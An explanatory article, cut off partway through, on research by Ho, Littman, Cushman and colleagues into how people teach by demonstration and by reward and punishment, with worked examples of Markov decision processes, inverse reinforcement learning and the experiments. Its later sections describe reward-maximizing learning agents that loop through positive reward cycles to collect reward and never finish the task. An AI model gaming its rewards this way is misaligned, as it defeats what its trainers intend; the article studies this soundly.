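# Michael Littman, Mark Ho and Fiery Cushman on Teaching by Demonstration and Reward

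## The collaboration and the ideas it builds on

Michael Littman is a computer scientist at Brown University who works on reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. Between 2015 and 2021, he and the psychologists Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman and Joseph Austerweil studied how people teach, joined on two papers by the computer scientist James MacGlashan. They looked at two methods. In teaching by demonstration, the teacher performs a task while the learner watches. In teaching by evaluative feedback, the learner acts and the teacher rewards or punishes the action to change what the learner does later.

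With either method, the right way to teach depends on what the teacher assumes about the learner. Parents who give a four-year-old a sticker for using the toilet may expect the child to want more stickers and so use the toilet again. Or they may expect the child to reason that parents don't hand out stickers for nothing, so using the toilet must be the right thing to do. When demonstrating, a teacher also has to make assumptions about the learner. A cook who prepares a chicken alone works as efficiently as hygiene allows, but may wash up more thoroughly and visibly in front of a beginner, assuming the beginner is trying to work out which steps matter. The group found that people who mean to teach change their demonstrations to make them more informative. They also found that people tend to use reward and punishment to mark actions as right or wrong, even when the learner only collects rewards.

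### The authors and the papers

Ho's curriculum vitae lists a master's degree in computer science (2015) and a doctorate in cognitive science (2018), both from Brown. Austerweil chaired Ho's dissertation committee, which included Cushman and Littman. Littman also advised Ho's master's project, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, which already contrasts rewards as incentives with rewards as communication.

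The papers list Littman and MacGlashan in Brown's computer science department and Cushman in Harvard's psychology department. Austerweil was at Brown for the first paper and at the University of Wisconsin-Madison for the later ones. Ho moved to Princeton after the doctorate and is now an assistant professor of psychology at New York University, according to Deep RL Course's *Mark Ho*. Littman is still at Brown, and his faculty page, Brown CS's *Michael L. Littman*, lists him as University Professor of Computer Science and Associate Provost for Artificial Intelligence.

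The main papers are these:

- *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), by Ho, Littman and colleagues, is a conference paper that sets out two kinds of learner a teacher might have in mind, and a dog-training task that separates them. The sticker example comes from it.
- *Showing versus Doing* (2016), by Ho, Littman and colleagues, turns to demonstration and gives a mathematical model of it. The chicken is from here.
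- *Social is special* (2017), by Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, is a theoretical article on why a learner should treat praise from a person differently from a reward that the environment happens to supply.
- *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), by Ho, Littman and colleagues, extends the 2016 model to the person who watches.
- *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, is the full journal treatment of feedback.
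- *Communication in Action* (2021), by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, is the full journal treatment of demonstration.

These six papers are closer to two research programs than to six independent bodies of evidence. One program is on feedback and the other is on demonstration, and each has a short early version and a long later one. The 2019 article includes early data from the 2015 conference paper, and the 2021 article grew out of the 2016 and 2018 papers.

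Both psychologists and computer scientists had reasons to want an answer. Ho and colleagues recount in the 2017 article that psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s tried to explain the socialization of children through operant conditioning, the learning from reward and punishment they had seen in rats and pigeons. The field later moved on to other explanations, such as observation and instruction, which left the role of praise and scolding unclear. Computer scientists had built agents that maximize reward, but when they let people train these agents, the agents often unlearned their lessons or picked up behavior that nobody intended. Psychologists knew a good deal about how people read one another's intentions, including the intention to teach, but they mostly lacked a precise account of what a learner does with a reward, which reinforcement learning supplied.

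### Reward, value and policy on a small grid

This example, adapted from the 2015 dog-training task, uses a three-by-three yard of tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left, and the door of the house is at the bottom right. A path runs up the left side, along the top and down the right side to the door. The center and bottom middle tiles are flower garden.

The group's models treat a task like this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a situation in which an agent makes a series of choices. It has five parts, here with illustrative numbers:

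- the states, which are the nine tiles the dog can stand on;
- the actions open to the dog in each state, which are steps to a neighboring tile;
- the transition function, a rule that gives the next state for each state and action (a step up from the bottom left leads to the middle left);
- the reward function, a rule that says how good or bad each state or action is in itself: say −5 for entering a garden tile, +10 for reaching the door and 0 for a path tile;
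- the discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for each step the agent has to wait for it. Let it be 0.9.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. How the dog got to a tile makes no difference.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Follow the path to the door" is one policy and "cut straight through the garden" is another. To compare them, add up the rewards that each one brings, with the later ones discounted. If r₁ is the reward from the next step, r₂ the reward from the step after it, and so on, the total is

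r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This total (or its average, where chance plays a part) is the value of the starting state under that policy. The path takes six steps and gives a reward only on the last, so its value is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. The shortcut takes two steps and has a value of −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, so the best policy is to follow the path. If the penalty for crossing the garden were only 2, the shortcut's value would be 7, and the best policy would be to take it.

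For each tile, the table lists the reward for entering it, followed by the value of standing on it if the dog acts as well as possible from then on.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | path: 0; 7.3 | path: 0; 8.1 | path: 0; 9 |
| **Middle** | path: 0; 6.6 | garden: −5; 9 | path: 0; 10 |
| **Bottom** | start: 0; 5.9 | garden: −5; 10 | door: +10; end |

Reward and value differ throughout this table. Most path tiles bring no reward, yet they have value because they lead to the door. The garden tile at the bottom middle is unpleasant to enter, but a dog already standing there is one step from 10 points.

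Values, unlike rewards, also have to be consistent with one another. Each value on the path is 0.9 times the value of the next tile, up to the tile beside the door. Ho and colleagues (2017) give the example of someone who opens a jar only for the honey. That person cannot sensibly set a high value on opening the jar and a low value on reaching into it. Rewards can differ without being inconsistent, as when a person who cannot digest lactose finds ice cream delicious and then feels sick.

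The distinction therefore matters for teaching, as when the owner praises the dog for its first step up the path. If the dog treats the praise as a reward, the owner has added a new source of points to the yard, and the best policy may change. The rewards stay the same if the dog instead treats the praise as information about which step is correct, and it still learns something about how to act.

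### Learning from rewards, and inferring them

In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without the table and learns by trying actions, seeing which rewards follow, and adjusting its behavior to collect more reward in the long run. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

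Suppose all the estimates start at zero and move halfway each time. The first time the dog walks the path to the door, only the last step's estimate changes, rising from 0 to 5. On the second walk, the estimate for the step before it rises to 2.25, which is half of 0.9 × 5. Credit spreads backward one step per walk, so the dog has to complete the path six times before its first step gains any value. Computer scientists call this learning model-free because the agent never builds a model of the yard. A model-based learner records where each step leads and what reward it brings, and plans from that record, so it can work out the value of the whole path after finding the door once. Both kinds of learner aim to maximize reward.

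In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer instead watches an agent act and infers the reward function it is pursuing. Suppose a neighbor wants to know whether the dog minds the garden, and at first thinks it equally likely that the dog loses 5 points or none on a garden tile. If it loses 5, a first step up is worth 5.9 and a first step right is worth 4. If it loses none, up is worth 7.3 and right is worth 9. The neighbor assumes that the dog usually takes the better action but sometimes slips, and slips less often when the difference in value is large. Under the error rule that Ho and colleagues used in 2016, with its noise setting at 1, the dog steps up 87% of the time if it loses points in the garden and 15% of the time if it doesn't. After seeing the dog step up, the neighbor therefore raises the probability that it minds the garden from 50% to 85%.

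A longer walk would raise that figure further but leave some questions open. A dog that never slipped would take the path for any garden penalty above about 3.1 points, so the neighbor can't tell from its route whether its dislike of flowerbeds is mild or strong. The neighbor also assumes, as is normal in inverse reinforcement learning, that the dog is only trying to get to the door. An observer who assumes this is a literal observer. If the dog knew that the neighbor was watching and wanted to show that it disliked the garden, it might walk differently, and the neighbor should then interpret the walk differently too.

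### Choosing examples for a learner

Psychologists already had a theory of this kind of helpfulness, though for teaching concepts rather than actions. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, start from a learner who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem. The learner multiplies their prior belief in each hypothesis by the probability of seeing the data if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The probability of the data depends on how they were selected. Most models of learning had assumed that examples were drawn at random, but a teacher chooses them deliberately.

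In 2016, Ho and colleagues illustrated the difference with the concept "even numbers". A teacher could give the examples 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. The two sequences would be equally likely if someone drew three even numbers at random, putting each one back before the next draw. But the second is more useful for teaching, because a beginner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that "even number" means "the number 2".

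A numerical example shows how lopsided this is. Suppose the learner at first considers three concepts equally likely: the number 2, the even numbers up to 202, and all whole numbers up to 202. There are 101 even numbers in that range, so if the concept is "even", any particular sequence of three has a probability of 1 in 101³, or about one in a million. If the concept is "the number 2", the sequence 2, 2, 2 is certain. After seeing it, the learner gives "even" a probability of about one in a million. The sequence 2, 18, 202 instead rules out "the number 2" and makes "even" eight times as likely as "all whole numbers", because each example is twice as likely under the concept with half as many numbers. The learner then gives "even" a probability of 89%.

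The teacher in the model picks examples by looking ahead to these conclusions. In symbols, with d for the data and h for the concept the teacher has in mind,

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors the best examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among examples that fit the concept. At α = 1 the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would bring the learner to 80% belief in the concept as one that would bring the learner to 40%, and at α = 2 four times as likely. As α grows without limit, the teacher always picks the best example. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. They let the teacher sometimes pick other examples because the teacher may be wrong about what the learner has in mind.

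That worry is justified. Suppose the learner also considers, as equally likely, "numbers up to 202 written only with the digits 0, 1, 2 and 8". Only 34 numbers fit that description, and 2, 18 and 202 are among them, so the learner would prefer it to "even" by about 26 to 1. How good a set of examples is depends on which alternatives the learner has in mind, so the theory works only as well as the teacher's guess about what those are.

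The learner can also take into account that the teacher is trying to help. Such a learner replaces the probability of a random draw with the probability that a helpful teacher would choose these examples. But the helpful teacher's choice depends on what the learner will conclude, so each side's reasoning depends on the other's. To solve this, Shafto and colleagues begin with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would conclude, work out what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat these steps until nothing changes. The process can have more than one stable result, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. Shafto and colleagues do not assume that people go through these rounds in their heads.

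Their simplest illustration is a game in which the teacher has a rectangle in mind and marks points on a board as inside or outside it. If the teacher can mark two inside points, they should be at opposite corners. A learner who expects corners will draw the smallest rectangle that contains both points, which makes corners the right choice. A single outside point should go just beyond the edge, where it rules out as many larger rectangles as possible.

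In 2016, Ho and colleagues applied this theory to actions. The concept becomes a reward function, and the example becomes a sequence of moves, such as one of the dog's walks to the door. They kept only the first round of the reasoning, in which the demonstrator chooses moves for a literal observer, who assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The 2018 and 2021 papers add a pragmatic observer, who assumes the demonstrator chose the moves to inform.

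## How people change a demonstration when they mean to teach

### A model of showing

The 2016 model starts with a demonstrator who is only doing the task. This doer works out Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward, and then picks an action with probability

P_doing(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

Here R is the reward function, and the sum is over every action a′ available to the doer in that state. Computer scientists call this rule softmax, and the neighbor used it to interpret the dog's first step. When λ is near zero, the doer almost always takes the best action, and the choices become more random as λ grows. Ho and colleagues call λ an inverse temperature, but they divide by it, so it acts as a temperature. The probability of a whole trajectory j, a sequence of states and actions, is the product of the probabilities of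 its actions.

Next comes the literal observer, who sees the trajectory and applies Bayes' theorem to infer the reward function:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R)

The prior P(R) is the same for every reward function. Finally, a demonstrator who is showing the task picks a trajectory according to what this observer would conclude from it:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

This is the rule for choosing examples again, with a trajectory in place of the example.

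Suppose there are two goals, A and B. Someone pursuing A takes path 1 or path 2, and someone pursuing B takes path 1 or path 3, each with probability 0.5. Path 1 is equally likely under both goals, so it leaves the observer's belief in A at 0.5. Path 2 makes the observer certain of A, and path 3 rules A out. A demonstrator who wants to show that the goal is A therefore gives path 1 a weight of 0.5 and path 2 a weight of 1 when α = 1, and takes path 2 with probability 2/3. When α = 2, the weights are 0.25 and 1, and the probability rises to 0.8.

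The last formula has no term for the demonstrator's own reward. Effort matters only because the model excludes trajectories that are too long or that a doer would almost never take. The model does not penalize detours in the remaining trajectories, so it predicts that people who are showing will sometimes loop back to a tile to repeat an especially informative step.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and colleagues tested these predictions on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, they recruited 60 people and analyzed data from 59. Participants moved around a grid with three marked tiles, and on each trial they knew which tile held the reward. Those in the doing group earned a bonus for reaching it. In the showing group, the bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing the participant's moves. The partner had not been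 told where the reward was.

For one of the goals, a player could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first looks like heading for another goal in the lower right, so someone who is showing should go up first. Two of the three goals offered a choice like this, and each came up three times. People who were showing took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of the three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing.

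For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups. But people who were showing changed direction more than once on 0.83 of the three trials, against 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that the people showing were trying to appear to head straight for the goal. If so, they expected their partners to notice directness, which the model's observer does not consider.

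In one of the six anonymous reviews that the conference published, a reviewer of the submitted version asked what use the clearer routes were, since arriving at a goal already reveals which goal it is. In the final paper, Ho and colleagues agree that arriving is enough and interpret the result as a sign that people disambiguate their goal even when they don't need to. They report no data on what partners learned from these routes, so the experiment is evidence that people tend to disambiguate, but not that doing so helps their partners.

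In the second experiment, the route mattered more. Players crossed a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which made eight possible reward functions. Each player did one round with each function. All players knew which colors were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that another person would watch their moves, without seeing the points, and then use what they had learned on a different grid. The points that person earned would count toward the player's bonus. Ho and colleagues analyzed data from 58 people, 29 in each group.

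| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy, higher is more varied) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits that were to colored tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Times the player returned to a state | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences are in the direction the model predicts. A player who wanders over both safe colors, and stays on them when white tiles are available, gives the observer good reason to think those colors are harmless.

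Ho and colleagues detected no difference between the groups in points won. As one reviewer pointed out, a longer path over safe tiles earned exactly as much as a short one. Showing took these players more time but lost them no points, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would give up reward to teach.

Another reviewer wondered whether people who were showing had just behaved more randomly, since a random walker also visits more kinds of tile and retraces steps. In the final paper, Ho and colleagues set the doing model's randomness to whatever level best fit the data. The showing model still fit the showing group better than the doing model did, but it fit the doing group worse. The showing model has more adjustable settings, which would help it fit both groups, so its poorer fit to the doing group suggests that the extra settings alone don't explain its better fit to the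 showing group.

They also gave the trajectories to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which interprets moves as a literal observer would. It adjusts a reward for each tile color to make the observed moves as probable as possible. The algorithm came closer to the true rewards when it learned from showing than from doing, both with people's trajectories and with the model's.

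Ho and colleagues let the algorithm give a positive reward only to the goal tile, which probably helped. Without that limit, if a person circled on a safe orange tile, an algorithm that assumes the person is doing the task rather than teaching it might conclude that orange tiles are worth points. With the reward for orange capped at zero, the most favorable conclusion it can reach is that orange is harmless, which is correct.

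### Planning for what the observer will believe

The later papers replace the list of trajectories with step-by-step planning. The demonstrator now keeps track of two things, the position on the grid and what a literal observer believes so far. In the 2021 version, each step brings a combined reward of

r + β × (b′(w) − b(w))

where r is the ordinary reward for the step, w is the true state of affairs, and b(w) and b′(w) are the probabilities that the observer gives to it before and after the step. The setting β says how much the demonstrator cares about informing. In their simulations of the colored grid, Ho and colleagues set it to 10. Raising the observer's belief in the truth by 20 percentage points was then worth 2 points, as much as one dangerous tile costs. The demonstrator plans ahead to maximize the discounted total, as in any Markov decision process.

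Unlike the 2016 formula, this version can weigh the wish to inform against the demonstrator's own reward. It can also handle long loops and tasks where actions have uncertain results.

Experiment 1a in the 2021 article applies this model to the colored grid, but it should not count as a replication. It has the same task as the second 2016 experiment, the same 60 recruits with two lost, and the same 29 people in each group. In the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues say they reused the 464 demonstrations from 2016, and the 2021 article also has 464. The analysis is new. Ho and colleagues fitted the model to each person with and without its communicative part, and measured how much that part improved the fit. If that part added nothing, each group's improvement score would be about 87. The score was 101 in the doing group, within the range of chance, and 392 in the showing group.

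### Risky jumps

The 2021 article includes a new experiment with 80 demonstrators, in which showing could lose a player points. Players had to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Stepping off a green "jumper" tile sometimes carried the player two tiles instead of one. This happened three quarters of the time if the jumpers were strong and one quarter of the time if they were weak. The players knew which kind they had. Each of the 41 people in the showing group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind it was.

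Suppose a red tile lies just beyond a jumper, and walking around the tile takes four extra steps. Someone who tries to jump over it loses an average of 2.5 points if the jumper is strong and 7.5 if it is weak. Someone who is only doing the task will therefore usually jump if the jumper is strong and walk around if it is weak.

Now suppose a player tries the jump and lands on the red tile. Weak jumpers fail three times as often as strong ones, so an observer who looks only at the outcome, and who started at 50%, will now think there is a 25% chance that the jumper is strong. Another observer might also consider what the player was trying to do. Say this observer expects players to attempt the jump 60% of the time with a strong jumper and 10% with a weak one. The probability of an attempt that fails is then 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 if the jumper is strong and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 if it is weak, so after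 seeing the failed jump, this observer correctly raises their belief that the jumper is strong from 50% to 67%.

For an observer who looks only at outcomes, a jump over harmless tiles would be as informative as a risky jump, without the risk. Ho and colleagues simulated demonstrators planning for this kind of observer and for one who reads intentions. Both jumped more than a simulated person simply doing the task, but only the demonstrator planning for an observer who reads intentions took more risky jumps. Real people who were demonstrating made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people simply doing the task, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. The demonstrators seem to have counted on their partners to see what they were attempting.

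The fit was less clean than on the colored grid. The communicative part of the model improved the fit for the doing group too, with a score of 174 where about 117 would be expected by chance, but it improved the fit far more for the showing group (1,328 against about 123). In the fitted models, pure chance also accounted for 18% of choices in the showing group and only 3% in the doing group. Under the model, some of the extra variety in showing was therefore noise, so the reviewer's worry about randomness was partly right here.

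### What observers learn

A demonstration meant to teach may be more informative in itself, and an observer who knows its purpose may also learn more from it. The model's pragmatic observer uses this knowledge by applying Bayes' theorem to the choices of someone who is trying to teach.

In a variant of the earlier example, someone pursuing B always takes path 1. A literal observer who sees path 1 gives B a probability of 2/3. But at α = 1, someone showing A would take path 1 only a quarter of the time, because path 2 is clearer evidence of A. A pragmatic observer takes this into account and gives B a probability of 4/5. People interpret language in a similar way. A friend who says they ate "some of the pizza" has probably left some, because otherwise they would have said "all".

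Ho and colleagues showed the 464 colored-grid demonstrations to new participants, who judged whether each color was safe. Two people saw each demonstration without being told its purpose, and two others were told beforehand that their partner was trying to show them which colors were safe. The 2018 and 2021 papers both report this experiment, with the same estimates, so it too counts as one experiment.

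According to the papers, showing increased accuracy by 1.5 times and the instruction increased it by 1.14 times. These figures come from logistic regression, so they are odds ratios. For an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, showing would raise accuracy to about 82% and the instruction would raise it to about 77%.

The second effect is small and only just statistically significant. The instruction raised confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as showing did, but it improved accuracy much less than showing did. Ho and colleagues did not detect a larger benefit from the instruction when the demonstrator really had been showing. The instruction may have helped people read the demonstrator's intentions, or just made them pay closer attention.

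In the jumper task, 320 observers each watched one demonstrator play 16 rounds and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Showing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. (The article gives 2.31, but its coefficient of 0.90 works out to 2.46.) That would raise the same observer's chance of answering correctly from 75% to 88%. Telling observers that their partner was trying to teach them had no detectable effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation could add little because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations already differed so much in quality.

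The evidence that demonstrators adapt is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adult observers adjust their interpretation. Ho and colleagues find larger effects of interpretation in three earlier studies of infants and young children. In one, by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), infants watched an adult turn on a light by touching it with their head. When the adult had first got the infant's attention, infants copied the head touch more often if the adult's hands had been free than if they had been holding a blanket. When the adult had not, there was no detectable difference. In the model, a literal observer can dismiss the head touch as a slip, but a pragmatic observer concludes that using the head must matter. The model reproduces the main patterns in all three studies, but Ho and colleagues built these versions of it after the results were known, so this is weaker support than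 a successful prediction.

In all these studies, observers learned from an instruction or some direct contact that the action was for their benefit. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues studied how people recognize this from the action and its setting. Thirty students watched an actress make movements such as drinking from a mug, and rated how communicative each one seemed on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.2 when the object was in the actress's hand, 5.3 when it stood untouched on the table, and 3.9 when it was missing. The movements looked most communicative when viewers could tell what the practical goal was and see that the actress was not achieving it. This fits the group's view that people use their understanding of doing to understand showing.

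### Where the findings are weakest

The experiments used small grids and online participants playing for small sums. The demonstrators got no response from a learner, so they could not notice and correct misunderstandings. There were only eight reward functions or two kinds of jumper to tell apart, depending on the experiment. Demonstrators had learned these possibilities in training, whereas a cook teaching a beginner has no such list to work from.

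Even with a clear list, the model can be wrong about how learners interpret what they see. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of teaching rule on necklaces that teachers made to convey short patterns of beads. The rule described people's choices better than random selection did, but learners did best with necklaces made by people. The rule fit better when the researchers added a preference for patterns that appear in order from left to right, which human teachers may expect learners to look for.

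The model also requires a lot of computation. An observer's beliefs can change by any amount, so Ho and colleagues had to approximate them with a limited set of belief states, even on these small grids. They offer the model as an account of the problem people solve and leave open how people solve it.

Two later studies that include Ho as an author let teachers and learners interact over ten rounds. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had 164 pairs play a game in which the learner had eight seconds to collect objects, whose values depended on their color and shape. After each round the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the colors and shapes that the learner saw, while others saw only the values. Learners' average final scores were:

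| Teaching method | Teacher saw colors and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chatting with a teacher who couldn't see what the learner saw didn't help on average. Demonstration worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see this, but it conveyed less nuance. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to learn that circles were good, while those who had chatted with a fully informed teacher were better at learning which color of circle was worth most.

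*Show or tell?*, a follow-up by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), confirmed that language is better than demonstration for teaching complex rules. When the rules were harder, learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer simpler rules than the correct ones.

In both studies, most teachers who demonstrated played as well as they could. In the second, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score. The 2020 teachers' own scores did not count, so they could have picked up a single object to show its value, but Sumers and colleagues found no clear strategy of this kind. One possible reason is that good play in this game already teaches a lot, because every object the teacher collects or avoids is a clue, whereas an efficient route on the colored grid may never touch the tiles in question. Even so, the learners who struggled with complex rules could have benefited from more informative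 demonstrations, which their teachers mostly did not provide.

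## Whether people use reward and punishment to signal or to reinforce

### Two kinds of learner

A sticker for using the toilet can be an incentive or a message. In 2019, Ho and colleagues made this distinction precise by describing a learner suited to each use of feedback.

A reward-maximizing learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect, like any other reward, and picks the action with the highest value.

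An action-signaling learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy, which is the policy the teacher wants it to follow. It starts with a prior probability for every policy π that the teacher might have in mind, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(π | h) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

Here h is the history so far, and f₁ is the feedback for taking action a₁ in state s₁. The learner expects the teacher to reward actions that match the target policy and punish those that don't. It then takes the action most likely to be correct.

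In the version Ho and colleagues programmed, feedback f multiplies the odds that an action is correct by e^(2f). A biscuit counts as +1 and multiplies the odds by 7.4. Praise counts as +0.5 and multiplies them by 2.7, while a scolding (−0.5) divides them by 2.7. If the teacher does nothing, the odds don't change.

### Why a learner might treat praise as information

The 2017 article argues that learners gain more from feedback when they treat it as information. Ho and colleagues give the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to collect praise, sharing loses its value once he is no longer there to praise her. If she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, his absence tells her nothing new, and she can carry on. (This assumes that she doesn't expect praise every time. If she did, silence from a father who was watching might suggest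 a mistake.)

A learner who treats reward and punishment as signals can also draw conclusions about things the teacher never commented on. Suppose a mother scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach a shiny object on the counter that she knows is a butcher's knife. Because values have to be consistent, a toddler who learns that climbing onto the chair is bad can infer that reaching for the object is probably bad too. A toddler who simply dislikes being scolded learns only to avoid the chair.

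Ho and colleagues suggest that a learner may even adopt the teacher's goals. The daughter might come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. As evidence that rewards can have such lasting effects, they cite an experiment in which Cooke and colleagues (2011) gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children were still eating more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. But they may also have acquired the taste by eating more of it during training.

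If teaching by feedback relies on learners who can work out what the teacher means, it should be rare in other animals. Ho and colleagues found few clear cases. Meerkats give their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practice on, but this is neither reward nor punishment. The closest case was in cowbirds, where females respond to some songs with a stroke of the wing and males then sing those songs more often. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such teaching may just be hard to detect.

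Learners therefore have a reason to treat feedback as information. To test whether teachers expect this, the group needed a task in which the two learners would respond differently to the same feedback.

### A loop that pays

Suppose tile A leads to tile B, and tile B leads to the house. The owner gives the dog +1 for stepping from A to B, −0.5 for stepping back from B to A, and +1 for entering the house, which ends the session. The discount factor is 0.9.

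A reward-maximizing dog at B can go in and collect 1 point. Or it can step back, lose 0.5, and then earn 1 for returning to B, which is worth 0.9 because it comes a step later. It is then at B again and can repeat the loop. If L is the value of doing this forever,

L = −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81L

so L = 0.4/0.19, or about 2.1. The dog never goes in. Even a dog that knew the session would end soon would gain by delaying, since looping once and then going in is worth 1.21.

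This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. The owner can make the loop no longer worthwhile for the dog by raising the punishment to 0.71 for stepping back, or by cutting the reward for stepping from A to B to about 0.77. A less patient dog, with a discount factor below about 0.82, would go straight in.

The same feedback works well on an action-signaling dog. Suppose the dog starts out thinking that going in and stepping back from B are equally likely to be correct. A biscuit for going in raises its confidence that going in is correct to 88%, and a scolding for stepping back raises it to 95%. Rewards for reaching B don't tempt this dog to leave and come back, because it isn't trying to accumulate them.

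A task with only one choice can't separate the two learners. If an owner rewards a dog for pressing the left lever and punishes it for pressing the right one, both learners press the left lever. Most experiments on reward learning use tasks of this kind, in which people choose repeatedly among slot machines. Telling the learners apart requires a task in which an action changes which rewards are available next.

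### Feedback for single steps

The group's task used a yard like the one in the earlier example, but with the house at the top right, where the path ended. The other four tiles were garden. In Experiment 1a, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs take one step, covering every possible step from every tile. They responded on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The goal was for each dog to learn to reach the house by the path on its own.

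Afterward, participants said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback to no feedback. Thirty-five of the 39 thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises. For one shock followed by two praises, 16 thought the dog would prefer the feedback and 20 thought it would prefer none, so participants did not simply favor any mixture that included rewards.

Ho and colleagues used these answers to decide whether a loop through the garden would be rewarding for the dog. For loops along the path, they required only that the person had rewarded both the step forward and the step back. By this standard, 36 of the 39 people created at least one positive reward cycle. In a separate analysis, they calculated how a reward-maximizing dog would behave under each person's feedback. With a discount factor of 0.99, the dog would loop for 38 of the 39 people.

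However, a clustering analysis found two large groups that rewarded different things. One, with 15 people, rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as someone teaching an action-signaling learner would. The other, with 16, rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Neither hypothesis had predicted this second pattern. A reward-maximizing dog could collect treats by walking back and forth along the path, and an action-signaling dog would conclude that walking away from the house was correct.

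Eleven of those 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most had understood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or expected the dog to learn about types of tile. Either could still be communication, but the message would differ from the one the action-signaling learner expects. The group sizes also depend on how the similarity between people's responses is measured. Ho and colleagues used a different measure when they first reported this experiment in 2015, and found two groups of 17. Only one person gave feedback suited to a reward-maximizing learner.

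Experiment 1b tested whether the wording of the scale mattered, since a biscuit looks like an incentive and praise looks like a message. Forty people used a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and another 40 used one with only scolding and praise. Cycles were created by 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second. Ho and colleagues also found no difference between the groups in how strongly people rewarded or punished the dogs' steps.

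### Training that goes well

People might give generous rewards early in training and withdraw them once the dog knows what to do. In Experiments 2a and 2b, people therefore trained a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback they gave. The dog then walked perfectly for several days before making a six-step loop up the path, across the top and back through the garden. The table gives the total feedback for this loop and for the same steps in Experiment 1a.

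| Experiment | People | Perfect days before the loop | Average total feedback for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | none (separate dogs) | +1.20 |
| 2a | 37 | 2 | +0.67 |
| 2b | 41 | 7 | +0.19 |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rewards for intermediate steps, the correct steps before the dog enters the house, also shrank, but on the day of the loop were still about 0.65 in Experiment 2a and 0.43 in Experiment 2b.

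Ho and colleagues argue that someone designing incentives would have made sure the loop clearly gave no net reward, and that other loops in Experiment 2b may still have given one. But the steady decline makes Experiment 2b weaker evidence than Experiment 1a. People may have been slowly withdrawing an incentive, or they may have seen less need to tell the dog what it already knew.

A positive total also doesn't guarantee that a reward-maximizing dog would choose the loop. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues define a positive reward cycle more strictly, as a loop worth more than following the target policy. At a discount factor of 0.9, a six-step detour cuts the value of later rewards by 47%, so a patient dog might take the +0.67 loop and a less patient one might go to the house instead.

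### Training learners that exploit rewards

In Experiment 3, the learners responded to what people did. Each of its three versions had 180 participants, 30 for each of six learning algorithms. Two algorithms were action-signaling and differed in their priors over policies. The other four, two model-free and two model-based, maximized reward. In each pair, one algorithm started with high expectations of untried actions and the other with neutral ones.

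People trained a virtual dog for ten days. Each day ended after ten steps or when the dog reached the house, which took at least four steps. In Experiment 3a, the dog took a random action 20% of the time. Experiment 3b removed this randomness. Experiment 3c restored the randomness but replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy named Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom on a wood floor without stepping on a white carpet.

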